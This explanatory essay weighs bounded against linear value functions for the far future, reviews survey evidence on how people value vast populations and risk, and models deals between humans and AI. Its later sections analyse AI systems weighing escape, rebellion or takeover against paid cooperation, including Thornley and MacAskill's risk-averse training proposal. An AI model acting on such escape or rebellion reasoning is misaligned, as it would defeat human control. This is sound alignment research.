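| 0% | 10 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2% | −9.8 | −0.91 |

Whether humanity's 1% is enough therefore depends almost entirely on what happens in the other 99%. Forethought points out that a bound on value makes a divided future good only if the other groups do not produce bad things. On the linear view, all three outcomes score within about 0.01 of zero, on a scale where the best possible future scores 1.

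### Whether a bound makes catastrophe the only concern

If value had an upper bound and every future in which civilisation survives came close to it, there would be little reason to work on anything except survival. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "Maxipok", is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought considers whether such a bound could justify the rule.

The essay's test case is a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make civilisation permanently 5% less valuable. On a linear view, the government would be a mistake, because it lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. Suppose instead that the 5% is a reduction in the amount of good and that K is a thousandth of what civilisation could produce. The government then raises expected value from 0.989 to 0.999, and the rule gives the right answer.

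Forethought nevertheless rejects boundedness as a defence of the rule. It objects that the ceiling must fall in a fairly small range, low enough for most futures to come close to it but high enough that the world isn't close to it already. The range is wide in one sense, since 10¹⁹ stars could support about 10³² times as much good as exists today if good grows in proportion to energy use. But it is hard to justify any particular point within that range.

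Forethought's more damaging objection is that the badness of very bad futures may grow in proportion to the suffering in them. Suppose a solar system is full of beings in agony, and a technology would either end their suffering painlessly or create ten times as many such beings. It seems plausible that using the technology is worth the risk only if the chance of the worse outcome is below 10%, which treats ten times as much suffering as ten times as bad. If badness keeps growing this way, catastrophic futures are not all about equally bad, and making a terrible future less terrible could matter as much as preventing it.

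A view that puts a low ceiling on how good the future can be, but no floor under how bad, can imply that extinction is better than survival. If common-sense eutopia is near the ceiling, a universe whose 10²² stars were all devoted to suffering would be roughly 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. If the probability of such a universe were above about one in 10²², humanity's survival would be worse in expectation than extinction. Someone who adopted a bound because a flourishing solar system seemed good enough would have to accept that conclusion, put a floor under how bad a future can be, or be almost certain that nothing so terrible could happen.

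## What is known about how people value vast futures

The case for a low ceiling on value starts from the intuition that a flourishing solar system is too good to gamble away, even for a chance of something vastly larger. Nobody knows how many people share that intuition. No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked how much better a billion thriving galaxies would be than one, or what share of the cosmos people would be content to leave to AI systems.

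Recent surveys cover related questions. Universe Today's *How the American Public Really Feels About the Booming Space Economy* (2026) reports that most of the 1,000 US voters polled supported space exploration. Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* covers views in many countries on how people should share the wealth that AI creates. Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey*, an older online poll, came closer by asking visitors whether they want life to spread into the cosmos and what a future civilisation should strive for. According to Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, 14,866 people took part, and about a third put minimising suffering first. But respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the public. Someone can also want life to spread without thinking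 the second billion galaxies are worth as much as the first.

The remaining evidence is indirect. It concerns human extinction, populations of up to ten billion, and money.

### Judgements of extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the first or second step down was bigger. The first is bigger if only the number of people killed matters, but the second is bigger if future generations get much weight, because survivors could rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original question, expected most people to choose the first step, but he thought the second was bigger.

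Other groups got altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that survivors could have a long future. In a fourth, this future would be very long and free of war, crime and sadness. The table shows the percentage who judged the step to extinction bigger.

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
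|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people. Those in the smallest sample considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. In the US sample, the sterilisation result did not differ significantly from the original.

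Many people apparently don't consider the future until somebody mentions it, and then give it a lot of weight. But we can't tell from their answers whether they hold a linear view or a bounded one, because extinction is far worse than a disaster followed by recovery even if one flourishing solar system achieves most of the value there could ever be. To find out, researchers would have to vary the size of the utopia, describing ten billion happy people to some participants and ten billion galaxies full of happy people to others.

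Later work confirms that most people consider extinction bad, though by a smaller majority. In a preliminary study by Schubert and colleagues, 78% of 183 Americans said so. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found 66% to 70% in two American samples and one Chinese sample. Part of the drop may be because the later participants could also answer "neither good nor bad", which 21% to 27% did.

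Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. The median answer was 30% among 185 Americans and 40% among 143 Chinese participants. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first answered the same question about a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. That is still very high if lives count in proportion to their number. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the loss of the city, so anyone who would make saving the city the top priority if its destruction were certain should do the same for humanity at an extinction risk of one in 8,000, even without counting future generations.

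The lower threshold had no detectable effect on how participants ranked extinction against healthcare, education and other causes. In another experiment with 568 people, a short course in multiplying probabilities by stakes changed neither the threshold nor the ranking. People's stated thresholds may not drive their priorities. Among the 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, but 71% gave a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, so at least a third gave both answers, which conflict.

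### Ten times as many happy people

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues ran nine experiments with more than 4,000 Americans for *Population ethical intuitions* (2022). In one, 789 people compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years and have several Earth-like planets. One civilisation in each pair was ten times as large as the other, and everyone in both was equally well off. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger), with 4 as the midpoint.

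| Lives | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

On a linear view, going from the smaller to the larger happy civilisation in the last pair adds a million times as much value as it does in the first pair. On a logarithmic view the gains are equal, and on a bounded view they shrink towards zero. None of these views explains why participants preferred a billion happy people to ten billion. When asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation, their median answer was only 1.5 million people.

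The results for neutral lives help to explain this decline. Neutral lives add no happiness, yet the preference for the larger civilisation falls by 1.17 points when lives are neutral, almost as much as the 1.41 points when they are happy. Most of the decline therefore seems to reflect a dislike of large populations, whether or not the people are happy. Caviola and colleagues ruled out overpopulation in the instructions and excluded anyone who rejected that assumption, but several participants still mentioned crowding. The difference between happy and neutral lives also shrinks, from 0.47 to 0.23 points, which would fit diminishing returns to happiness, though a seven-point scale can't show how steeply they diminish.

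In another experiment, 175 people judged the addition of one extremely happy person to a world. Those who imagined an empty world rated this a bigger improvement (5.64) than those who imagined a world of ten billion neutral people (4.74). Variable-value theories, which hold that each additional life adds less value, predict this difference. A concern for average happiness also predicts it, because the added person determines the average in an empty world but barely changes it in a world of ten billion.

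People care about average happiness. Caviola and colleagues asked 213 participants to choose between 1,000 people at the top of a happiness scale running from −100 to +100 and a larger group at +50. They answered on a scale where 7 favours the larger group. As that group grew from 100,000 to a billion, ratings rose only from 2.71 to 2.91 among participants told to follow their gut reaction, and from 3.28 to 3.55 among those told to think hard. Reflection therefore raised ratings more than making the group 10,000 times larger did. When the larger group was at +90 instead, both sets of participants preferred 100,000 people at that level to 1,000 at +100.

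Someone who cares about average happiness might not mind losing half the stars, since the people around the other half could live just as well. But the evidence is too mixed to attribute that view to the public. In another experiment, 237 people tended to think it better not to add 1,000 mildly happy people to 1,000 extremely happy ones, but when asked in general terms, they said it was good for happy people to come into existence even if they were less happy than average.

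Two experts reviewed these experiments for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. One objected that averaging the answers of people with opposed moral positions may produce a view that nobody holds, and that participants had no experience of choosing between populations. David Reinstein, who summarised the reviews, looked for follow-up studies and found none. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that the experiments included no astronomically large populations. The largest had ten billion people, somewhat more than are alive now, whereas the cosmic endowment might support 10⁴⁷ simulated minds at a time.

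### Happiness against suffering

Caviola and colleagues also asked 474 people how happy a world would have to be for its existence to be better than its non-existence. When happiness was described as feeling like falling in love and unhappiness like torture, the average answer was that about 75% of the people, or of each person's time, would have to be happy. Because torture may be more intense than love, the researchers told 278 other people that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, and the average fell to about 61%. An answer of 61% requires roughly one and a half times as much happiness as suffering, but the most common answer was 51%, which gives the two almost equal weight.

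The wording of the questions may explain some of this. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, thought some of the results seemed contradictory, because participants elsewhere judged adding an unhappy person about as bad as adding a happy one was good. He suggested also asking when a world becomes "overall negative". If people want a clear margin before calling a world either positive or negative overall, they could appear to give suffering extra weight without doing so. Answers also depend on how people are asked to choose. In a pilot study with 172 people, the average participant wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before pressing a button to create a new world.

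Giving suffering modestly more weight than happiness can change whether a divided future is better than extinction. Suppose again that humans use ten of 1,000 units of resources perfectly while an AI turns 1% of the other 990 into suffering. With equal weights, the net total is 0.1. If suffering counts one and a half times as much as happiness, the total is −4.85, which is worse than extinction.

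The ratings for unhappy civilisations support the same conclusion. As the numbers rose, the preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger, while the preference for more happy people disappeared. A view on which good has an upper limit but bad has none would produce this pattern. The Center for Reducing Suffering infers that governments that truly represented such preferences would prioritise preventing the worst futures, though it does not claim that popular support would make this priority right. But part of the pattern could come from the dislike of large populations, which weakens the preference for more happy people and strengthens the preference for fewer unhappy ones.

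### Birds in oil ponds

*Scope insensitivity* is the tendency to neglect the size of a problem when judging how much it matters. The standard example is a 1992 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, who asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

If these figures showed what the birds were worth to people, returns would diminish extremely fast. The first 2,000 birds would be worth four cents each, and the next 198,000 together only $8, or about a thousandth as much per bird. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others suggested instead that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and put a price on how the image makes them feel. Critics blamed the questionnaire, which described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population,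 so respondents may have treated all three as roughly the same small fraction. The economist Richard Carson argued that in better surveys, people are usually willing to pay more for a larger amount of a good. But a slightly higher payment for a hundred times as many birds would still be far from proportional.

People may judge an outcome by the share saved as well as the amount. Caviola and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred saving 225 of 300 lives to saving 230 of 900, though this preference weakened when they reflected. One per cent of the reachable galaxies is 200 million galaxies, so survey respondents might be more pessimistic about keeping that share if they were given the percentage rather than the number.

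Economists can use an *adding-up test* to distinguish real diminishing value from confusion. One group is asked what it would pay to save 200,000 birds, and another what it would pay to save 2,000. A third is told that 2,000 are already safe and asked what it would pay to save the other 198,000. Suppose the first group offers about $88 and the second about $80. If value really diminishes, the third should offer about $8, so that the parts add up to the whole. If people are pricing a mental image of the birds rather than the number saved, the third group will probably offer something like $80 too, and the parts will add up to far more than the whole.

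In a version about galaxies, researchers could ask people how much of a fixed public fund should go to securing one galaxy, a hundred galaxies, or the other ninety-nine once the first is safe. Using public money would keep personal budgets from limiting the answers, since nobody can pay a hundred times $80 as easily as $80. Participants should see the options side by side, show that they can work out the totals, and have a chance to revise their answers. If participants who meet these conditions still value the other ninety-nine at almost nothing, that would be good evidence that value levels off for them.

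Poor arithmetic is unlikely to fully explain why people prefer a civilisation with a better average level of happiness. Caviola and colleagues described two civilisations with equal total happiness, or equal total unhappiness, to 825 people. Only 47% recognised that the totals were equal, and about a third or fewer could calculate them. But participants who got everything right showed the same preference as the rest.

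### Risk aversion over income

Economists have far more data on how quickly an extra dollar loses value to a person as their spending rises. They measure this with the same θ as in Growiec and Prettner's value functions, and call it the *coefficient of relative risk aversion* when it describes choices between gambles. In a survey of older Americans published in 1997, Robert Barsky and colleagues asked whether people would swap a secure income for an even chance of doubling it or losing a third. At θ = 2, where value is 1 − 1/c, doubling income from c = 1 raises value by 0.5 and losing a third lowers it by 0.5, so a person is indifferent. A person who is indifferent when the possible loss is a fifth has a θ of 3.76. Almost two thirds of respondents turned down even that gamble.

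Other methods give lower figures. Raj Chetty (2006) inferred an average of 0.71 from how working hours respond to wages and other income. Richard Layard and colleagues (2008) compared people's incomes with their reported happiness and got 1.26. A meta-analysis by Ali Elminejad and colleagues found an average of about 1 in economic research after correcting for the tendency to publish striking results, but between 2 and 7 in finance. The table shows how much of the gain over today would be lost if each figure held at every scale and humans kept 1% of resources.

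| θ | Source of the estimate | Loss after thousandfold growth | Loss after growth by 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | Working hours | 85% | 74% |
| 1 | Meta-analysis, economics | 67% | 9.1% |
| 1.26 | Reported happiness | 46% | 0.0004% |
| 3.76 | Gambles over income | 0.2% | practically nothing |

Estimates of 0.71 and 1.26 would both be ordinary in economics, but on a cosmic scale they imply opposite answers. The incomes in these studies mostly lie within a few factors of ten of each other, and θ may not stay the same over another twenty factors of ten. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that such extrapolation can fail badly. If a person who maximises expected utility would refuse, at every level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, that person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Hardly anybody is that cautious, so people's refusals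 of small bets aren't a reliable guide to how they value a fortune.

Each method also has its own distortions. A happiness scale has a top score, so the measured gains from extra income must shrink for people who are already near it. People may refuse to gamble with their income because they have a mortgage or fear change. Above all, these are estimates of what money is worth to its owner, not what additional lives would be worth.

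### What people do as they grow richer

People whose personal wants can be satisfied might keep what they need and devote the rest to others. If so, humans with vast resources would spend nearly all of them on whatever they thought best for the world, and the limit on their personal wants would matter little.

Suppose someone divides her income between her own spending, x, and giving, g, and values the result at ln x + b × g, where b measures how much she cares about others. She spends up to 1/b on herself and gives away the rest. If she gives away 2% of a $50,000 income, she spends $49,000 on herself. With a $100,000 income, she would still spend $49,000 on herself and give away the other 51%.

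Most people don't behave like this. According to the annual *Giving USA* reports, Americans have given away roughly 2% of their disposable income each year since the 1970s, while real income per person has more than doubled. Rich countries' spending on foreign aid fell from about 0.5% of national income in the early 1960s to about 0.33% in 2024. *Forbes* estimates that most of the 400 richest Americans have given away less than 5% of their wealth. Karen Dynan and colleagues (2004) found that people with higher lifetime incomes save a larger share of them, so money that people don't spend on themselves doesn't necessarily go to others.

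If giving also had diminishing returns, we would expect people to give a constant share of their income. With the value function ln x + b × ln g, where x is what a person spends on themselves and g is what they give, the person gives the same fraction at every income, about 2% if b = 0.02. If that continued on a cosmic scale, humans would use about 98% of the stars for themselves. But perhaps nobody is yet rich enough to have satisfied their selfish wants, or some of the money buys standing relative to others, which people never stop wanting. Present habits may also change completely once there is nothing left to buy.

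A commenter on the online essay *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* expects selfish consumption to be negligible, since the Milky Way alone has more than enough stars to give everyone alive a solar system. What happens to the other galaxies would then depend on people's tastes about the universe as a whole, and some people may prefer a clean, untouched universe to one full of joy. The essay itself warns that existing people might keep the population small to protect their own way of life, as homeowners do when they oppose new housing nearby. Some participants' preference for one billion happy people over ten billion suggests that this is a real possibility.

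### A checklist for using the evidence

Four questions help to decide how much weight a finding deserves.

- **Whose preferences are they?** Most of the participants above were Americans recruited online, and the people and AI systems who will live in the future took no part. A government that wants its citizens' consent needs to know how widely their answers vary as well as the average. Somebody trying to work out what is actually valuable can treat the answers as clues but need not follow the majority.
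- **Did people answer before or after reflection?** *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, warns that answers may be unstable when people have hardly thought about a subject. Being told to think hard for a few minutes is a weak test of what someone would believe after years of argument. A study that lets people see the consequences of their answers and revise them deserves more weight.
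- **Were they answering as consumers or as moral judges?** Working hours and insurance choices show what people want for themselves. They are relevant to how much a person would enjoy owning a second galaxy, but not to whether a trillion people living there would matter.
- **Were the outcomes certain or part of a gamble?** People who refuse to risk a good future for a larger one may object only to the risk, so researchers should also ask them to compare the two futures as certainties. If they then call a future with twice as many galaxies twice as good, their caution is no evidence that value levels off.

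## Choosing between a safe small share and a gamble for everything

Suppose AI systems with their own aims offer humanity a treaty. Humans would keep a fixed share of all future resources, and the AI systems would take the rest. Humans could accept, or try to keep control of everything and risk losing. Even someone who values the rest highly might be wise to accept a small share, because the alternative is a gamble.

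Let s be the share on offer, p the chance that an attempt to keep everything succeeds, and G the factor by which the economy will grow. If failure has a value of zero, the treaty is at least as good as the gamble when

u(sG) ≥ p × u(G)

This follows from the definition of a value function. The rule assumes the treaty is certain to hold. If the treaty might collapse and leave humans no better off than a failed attempt would, the left side has to be multiplied by the chance that the treaty holds.

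### The smallest acceptable share

Suppose the economy is a thousand times its current size, the chance of success is 90%, and failure leaves humans with today's living standard. The functions ln c and 1 − 1/c, and c − 1 for the linear view, all equal zero at today's resources (c = 1).

On the linear view, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 999, or 899.1. To match it, a safe share must give humanity about 900 times today's resources, which is 90% of the total. On the logarithmic view, the gamble is worth 0.9 × ln 1,000, or about ln 501, so 501 times today's resources is enough, which is about half the total. On the bounded view, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 0.999, or just under 0.9. Ten times today's resources has a value of 0.9, so a safe share of 1% is enough.

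The table gives the smallest acceptable share for other chances of success.

| Chance of keeping everything | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded (1 − 1/c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 99% | 93% | 9.1% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 50% |

Even someone with bounded values should turn down a guaranteed 1% share of resources if the attempt to keep everything is 99% likely to work. Accepting the 1% share means missing about a tenth of the possible gain, which is worse than a 1-in-100 chance of missing all of it.

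The size of the economy matters more here than it did for a simple loss. On the logarithmic view, the smallest acceptable share is G^(p−1), where G is the factor by which the economy grows and p is the gamble's chance of success. With a 90% chance of success, that share is 50% if the economy grows a thousandfold, but only 0.6% if it grows by a factor of 10²². This is because giving up a given fraction of resources always loses the same amount of logarithmic value, while a failed gamble loses more when the economy on offer is bigger. So someone with logarithmic values could regret losing 99% of the stars and still be right to accept that loss in exchange for safety. On the linear view, the smallest acceptable share stays at 90% however much the economy grows.

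### When failure means extinction

If failure kills everyone, the calculation needs a value for being alive. The economist Charles Jones supplies one in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a paper on how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. He sets the value of death at zero and starts from the figures US policymakers use to decide how much to spend on saving lives. These imply that a year of an average American's life is worth about $250,000, or six times their annual consumption.

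With today's consumption as c = 1, this makes the logarithmic function 6 + ln c and the bounded one 7 − 1/c. Under the bounded function, life today already has six sevenths of the maximum value that consumption could give it. The next table applies the treaty rule to these functions and to u = c, which represents the linear view, again with thousandfold growth and a 90% chance of success.

| If the attempt fails | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
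|---|---|---|---|
| Humans live as they do today | 90% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Humans die out | 90% | 28% | 0.14% |

Under the bounded function, 0.14% of the total is enough because it would make people 43% richer than they are now. If people chose between today's world and a gamble on thousandfold growth, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would be 99.9% under the linear function, 54% under the logarithmic one and 14% under the bounded one.

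Jones's own calculations allow for the timing of growth. In the simpler of his two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times annual consumption. On the logarithmic function, 6 + ln c reaches 10 after 40 years of growth, when people are 55 times richer and have run a one in three risk of extinction. On the bounded function, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. Jones made up the 1% figure as an illustration, and if the risk were 2% a year, people should not use the AI at all on either function.

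Jones also considers a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite at once. With a logarithmic or linear utility function, any risk short of certain extinction is then acceptable, which Jones finds unappealing. With the bounded function, the highest acceptable risk is 7.1%. Infinite consumption would add the missing seventh of life's possible value, but ordinary growth of 2% a year would supply half of that anyway, once future benefits are discounted. The singularity therefore adds only the other half, or 7.1%.

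The limit rises to 30% if AI also halves the death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 to 200 years. Longer lives can justify more risk because an extra year of life can be as good as the year before, even when the value of extra consumption is approaching a ceiling. If Jones also gives more weight to the far future, the limit falls to 3.1% without longer lives and rises to 91% with them. Part of the reason for the rise is that longer lives make the population larger when the birth rate stays the same. So a bound on the value of personal consumption does not by itself make large gambles unacceptable.

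Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths should accept less risk than these figures suggest.

People could also try to improve the odds. Jones (2025) starts from the same official values in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country's annual output per person. The best amount to spend depends on how much it reduces the risk. In a March 2025 draft, that amount averaged more than 8% of GDP a year across simulations with different assumptions, without counting future generations. With logarithmic values, raising the chance of success from 90% to 95% would raise the smallest acceptable share in the first table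 from 50% to 71%, so safety work also strengthens humanity's position in any negotiation.

The dangers of AI may also arrive before most of the gains. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that output depends on a chain of tasks, and that the few AI can't yet do will hold back growth. But an attacker needs to break only one link, such as a virology lab's security. If the risk comes decades before most of the wealth, the gamble is worth less to anyone who discounts the future.

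### Caution that does not come from the curve

In all of these calculations, caution comes only from the shape of the value function. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may also give extra weight to the worse results of a gamble. On this theory, a gamble with one bad and one good result is worth

u(bad) + r(p) × [u(good) − u(bad)]

where p is the chance of the good result and r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary average. If r(p) = p², a 90% chance counts as 81% and a 50% chance as 25%.

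With r(p) = p² and linear values, a person would accept a quarter of all resources for certain over a coin flip between everything and nothing, however large the total. That person would still see a certain loss of half the resources as a loss of half the value, while someone whose caution comes from a bounded value function may hardly mind it.

Some patterns of choice can reveal the difference. Suppose a woman prefers half of all resources for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of everything, an 88% chance of half and a 2% chance of nothing. She also prefers a 10% chance of everything to a 12% chance of half. If "nothing" has a value of zero and she maximises expected value, her first preference implies that 0.12 × u(half) is greater than 0.10 × u(everything), and her second implies the opposite, so no value function can produce both choices. Linear values with r(p) = p² can. The certain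 half then scores 0.5 and the first gamble 0.485, while the 10% chance of everything scores 0.010 and the 12% chance of half 0.007. The economist Maurice Allais made such patterns famous in the 1950s using choices about money.

Thornley and MacAskill (2026) point out in *Risk-Averse AIs* that Buchak's theory violates a standard axiom of decision theory. This exposes people who follow it to "money pumps", sequences of trades that look acceptable individually but together leave them worse off. They also describe an argument from repetition, which is that good and bad luck tend to even out over many independent gambles, so a cautious person may prefer taking all of them to refusing all of them. That argument is weaker when there is only one universe to gamble with.

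Someone with linear values and no special dislike of risk can also refuse many gambles. They should gamble only if the chance of success exceeds the share on offer, so if they could keep 60% for certain, they should refuse a 50% chance of everything. If failure would fill the universe with suffering, the smallest share they should accept is lower. For example, if failure is half as bad as success is good, the smallest share worth taking instead of a coin flip falls from 50% to 25%.

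Estimates of p also deserve suspicion. If several groups could each break the treaty, the most optimistic group will decide for everyone, and it has probably overestimated its chances. Most of the people at risk will not have agreed to the gamble. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI but shares the danger from it, and they conclude that fairness entitles her to part of the benefits. Even someone with linear values can refuse to stake her life without her consent.

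### Power over one life or ten

Bostrom and colleagues apply similar reasoning to power. They say that most people would much rather be certain of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Both options give control over one life on average, so a person who valued power linearly would be indifferent between them.

Bostrom and colleagues offer no survey data for this claim, though few readers will doubt it. But the preference may not reflect diminishing returns to power in general. Losing control of your own life means living under somebody else's orders, which is different from losing one of ten identical units. The example is good evidence that people want a guaranteed minimum of freedom, and Bostrom and colleagues use it to argue for inalienable rights and a wide distribution of power. It is little evidence of how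 much a person would value control over a second galaxy.

Their case for sharing wealth is stronger. Nobody knows who will build the most advanced AI, so parties with diminishing returns could all gain by agreeing in advance to share the proceeds. Suppose ten countries each have one unit of resources and an equal chance of winning a race. The total grows to 10,000 units, and the winner takes nearly all of it while the losers keep their one unit. On the logarithmic function, being in this race is worth the same as having 2.5 units for certain. An even split would give each country 1,000 units, 400 times as much. On a linear function, the race and the even split are equally good, so a country with linear values would have no reason of its own to sign the agreement.

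Anna Salamon described a more extreme choice in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a 2011 talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. She said the legal scholar Richard Posner had written about asking people to choose between a happy life in the United States for certain and a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting 10¹⁰⁰ years. Most apparently chose the ordinary life. Salamon would take the 10% chance, but suggested that nearly everyone would refuse if the odds were low enough, perhaps one in 10²⁰.

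### Why an AI might accept a small share

An AI considering rebellion faces the same kind of choice. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that this is less alarming when the AI is unsure of winning, because a lower chance of success makes peaceful cooperation relatively more attractive. Shulman suggested building systems whose wants humans could satisfy with few resources, and credibly promising to do so.

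In Salamon's example, an AI confined by its makers has an 80% chance of taking over the universe if it tries to escape and a 20% chance that humans catch it and shut it down. It could instead cooperate for a reward. Suppose it wants to make copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If the maximum is low enough, a trillionth of the universe supplies all the copies it wants, and it will prefer a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of everything. If the maximum is so high that it could use the whole universe, the 10% chance is worth 100 billion times as much as the trillionth.

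Salamon argued that an AI with even larger ambitions might become cautious again. An AI that wants 10²⁰⁰ copies can't come close to that number with known physics. Its best hope might be a tiny chance that undiscovered physics gives access to far more resources. It would then value a share of the universe mainly as a place for experiments, and a thousand times as many resources might not make a discovery a thousand times as likely. In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, an abstract for the same conference, Shulman went further and claimed that nearly all goals lead to caution about resources. That seems too strong, because an AI that wants 10²⁰⁰ copies might also want the whole universe so that nobody could interfere with its experiments.

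If humans and an AI both get diminishing returns from resources, both can gain from a deal to split them. With equal chances of winning a war, each would prefer half the universe for certain to a coin flip for all of it. The more steeply the AI's returns diminish, the smaller the share humans need to offer it.

### The $394 offer

Thornley and MacAskill propose that AI companies train AIs to have this kind of caution, as protection in case an AI has the wrong goals. An AI that values resources linearly and has a 50% chance of taking over would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating. Humans might be unwilling to give up that much, handing it over could help the AI seize the rest, and the AI might not believe such a promise.

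Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend training AI systems towards a function with a low ceiling:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. Suppose that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. Success brings so much wealth that u is practically 1, so rebellion is worth 0.5. The AI also thinks that humans have only a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay x dollars. It prefers to cooperate if

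0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

Dividing by 0.51 and rearranging gives e^(−0.01x) < 1/51, so x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or $393.18. The smallest sufficient whole-dollar offer is $394. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, a wage of about ten cents a day has the same value.

More generally, if q is the chance of payment and p the chance of a successful rebellion, the offer must exceed 100 × ln[q / (q − p)] dollars.

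| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of payment | Offer needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 50% | 51% | $393 |
| 50% | 50.1% | $622 |
| 98% | 99% | $460 |
| 51% | 50% | No offer is enough |

The AI's trust in the promise therefore matters far more than the size of the offer. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying much more than the minimum, partly because they may have misjudged the AI's caution and partly because AI systems may have interests that make higher pay fair.

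The number 0.01 in the function sets how quickly returns diminish, and many other values would work. With 0.000001 instead, the AI would be almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a coin flip for $2,001, and the offer would have to be $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. If the number were above about 0.07, returns would diminish too quickly, and the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

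The exponential form also keeps an AI's choices between gambles the same whether it has $1 or $1 million, because adding wealth multiplies the value of every later gain by the same factor. With 1 − 1/c, an AI would become more willing to take risks as its pay accumulated. The function also needs a ceiling, because without one a large enough prize would always make rebellion attractive. The drawback is that such an AI is extremely timid, in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. It would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill admit that this looks unwise, but they see no argument that would lead the AI to abandon its preferences, because they are consistent.

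### Power, promises and threats

The most serious limit of such deals, shown in the last row of the table, is that an AI will rebel whatever humans offer if it is more confident of winning than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this for extremely powerful systems, but reply that weaker systems will come first, and that humans could pay these to reveal any hidden goals and help align their successors. Salamon had also placed the useful deals in a middle range, where the AI is strong enough to be dangerous but not sure of winning. The benefit therefore depends on how long AIs stay in that range and whether humans use the time well.

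An AI may also doubt that it will get its money. Humans control most of what it sees, people will probably make false offers to test or trick AI systems, and society may have changed completely before a distant payment is due. Thornley and MacAskill answer that small sums are easy to promise credibly, since humans could pay them repeatedly and build up a record of doing so. A charitable trust with a legal duty to AI systems, or a right for AI systems to own property, could add assurance. A five-year delay in payment raises the necessary offer only from $394 to about $633. These replies are much less persuasive for an AI with linear values, because humans can't build up a record of transfers as large as half the universe.

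If a small sum can buy an AI's cooperation, a rival might offer more. But an AI that thinks the rival is at most 50% likely to pay will prefer a 51% chance of $394 from humans, even if the rival offers the whole universe.

Threats are harder to deal with because the function limits gains but not losses. In one example, an AI likes blue paperclips and hates red ones just as much, so its score is the number of blue ones minus the number of red ones. The function gives a score of −2,000 a value of about −485 million, while no number of blue paperclips can bring the value above 1. A one-in-a-billion chance that a rival would carry out a threat to make 2,000 red paperclips would therefore nearly cancel the value of the human offer.

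Thornley and MacAskill discuss the related worry that an AI this afraid of catastrophe might seize power to prevent one. They reply that a modest payment makes a catastrophe much less bad. If the AI can spend $394 on 394 blue paperclips, the score in the catastrophe rises from −2,000 to −1,606, which removes 98% of the disvalue. The AI would slightly prefer a 51% chance of this to a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe altogether.

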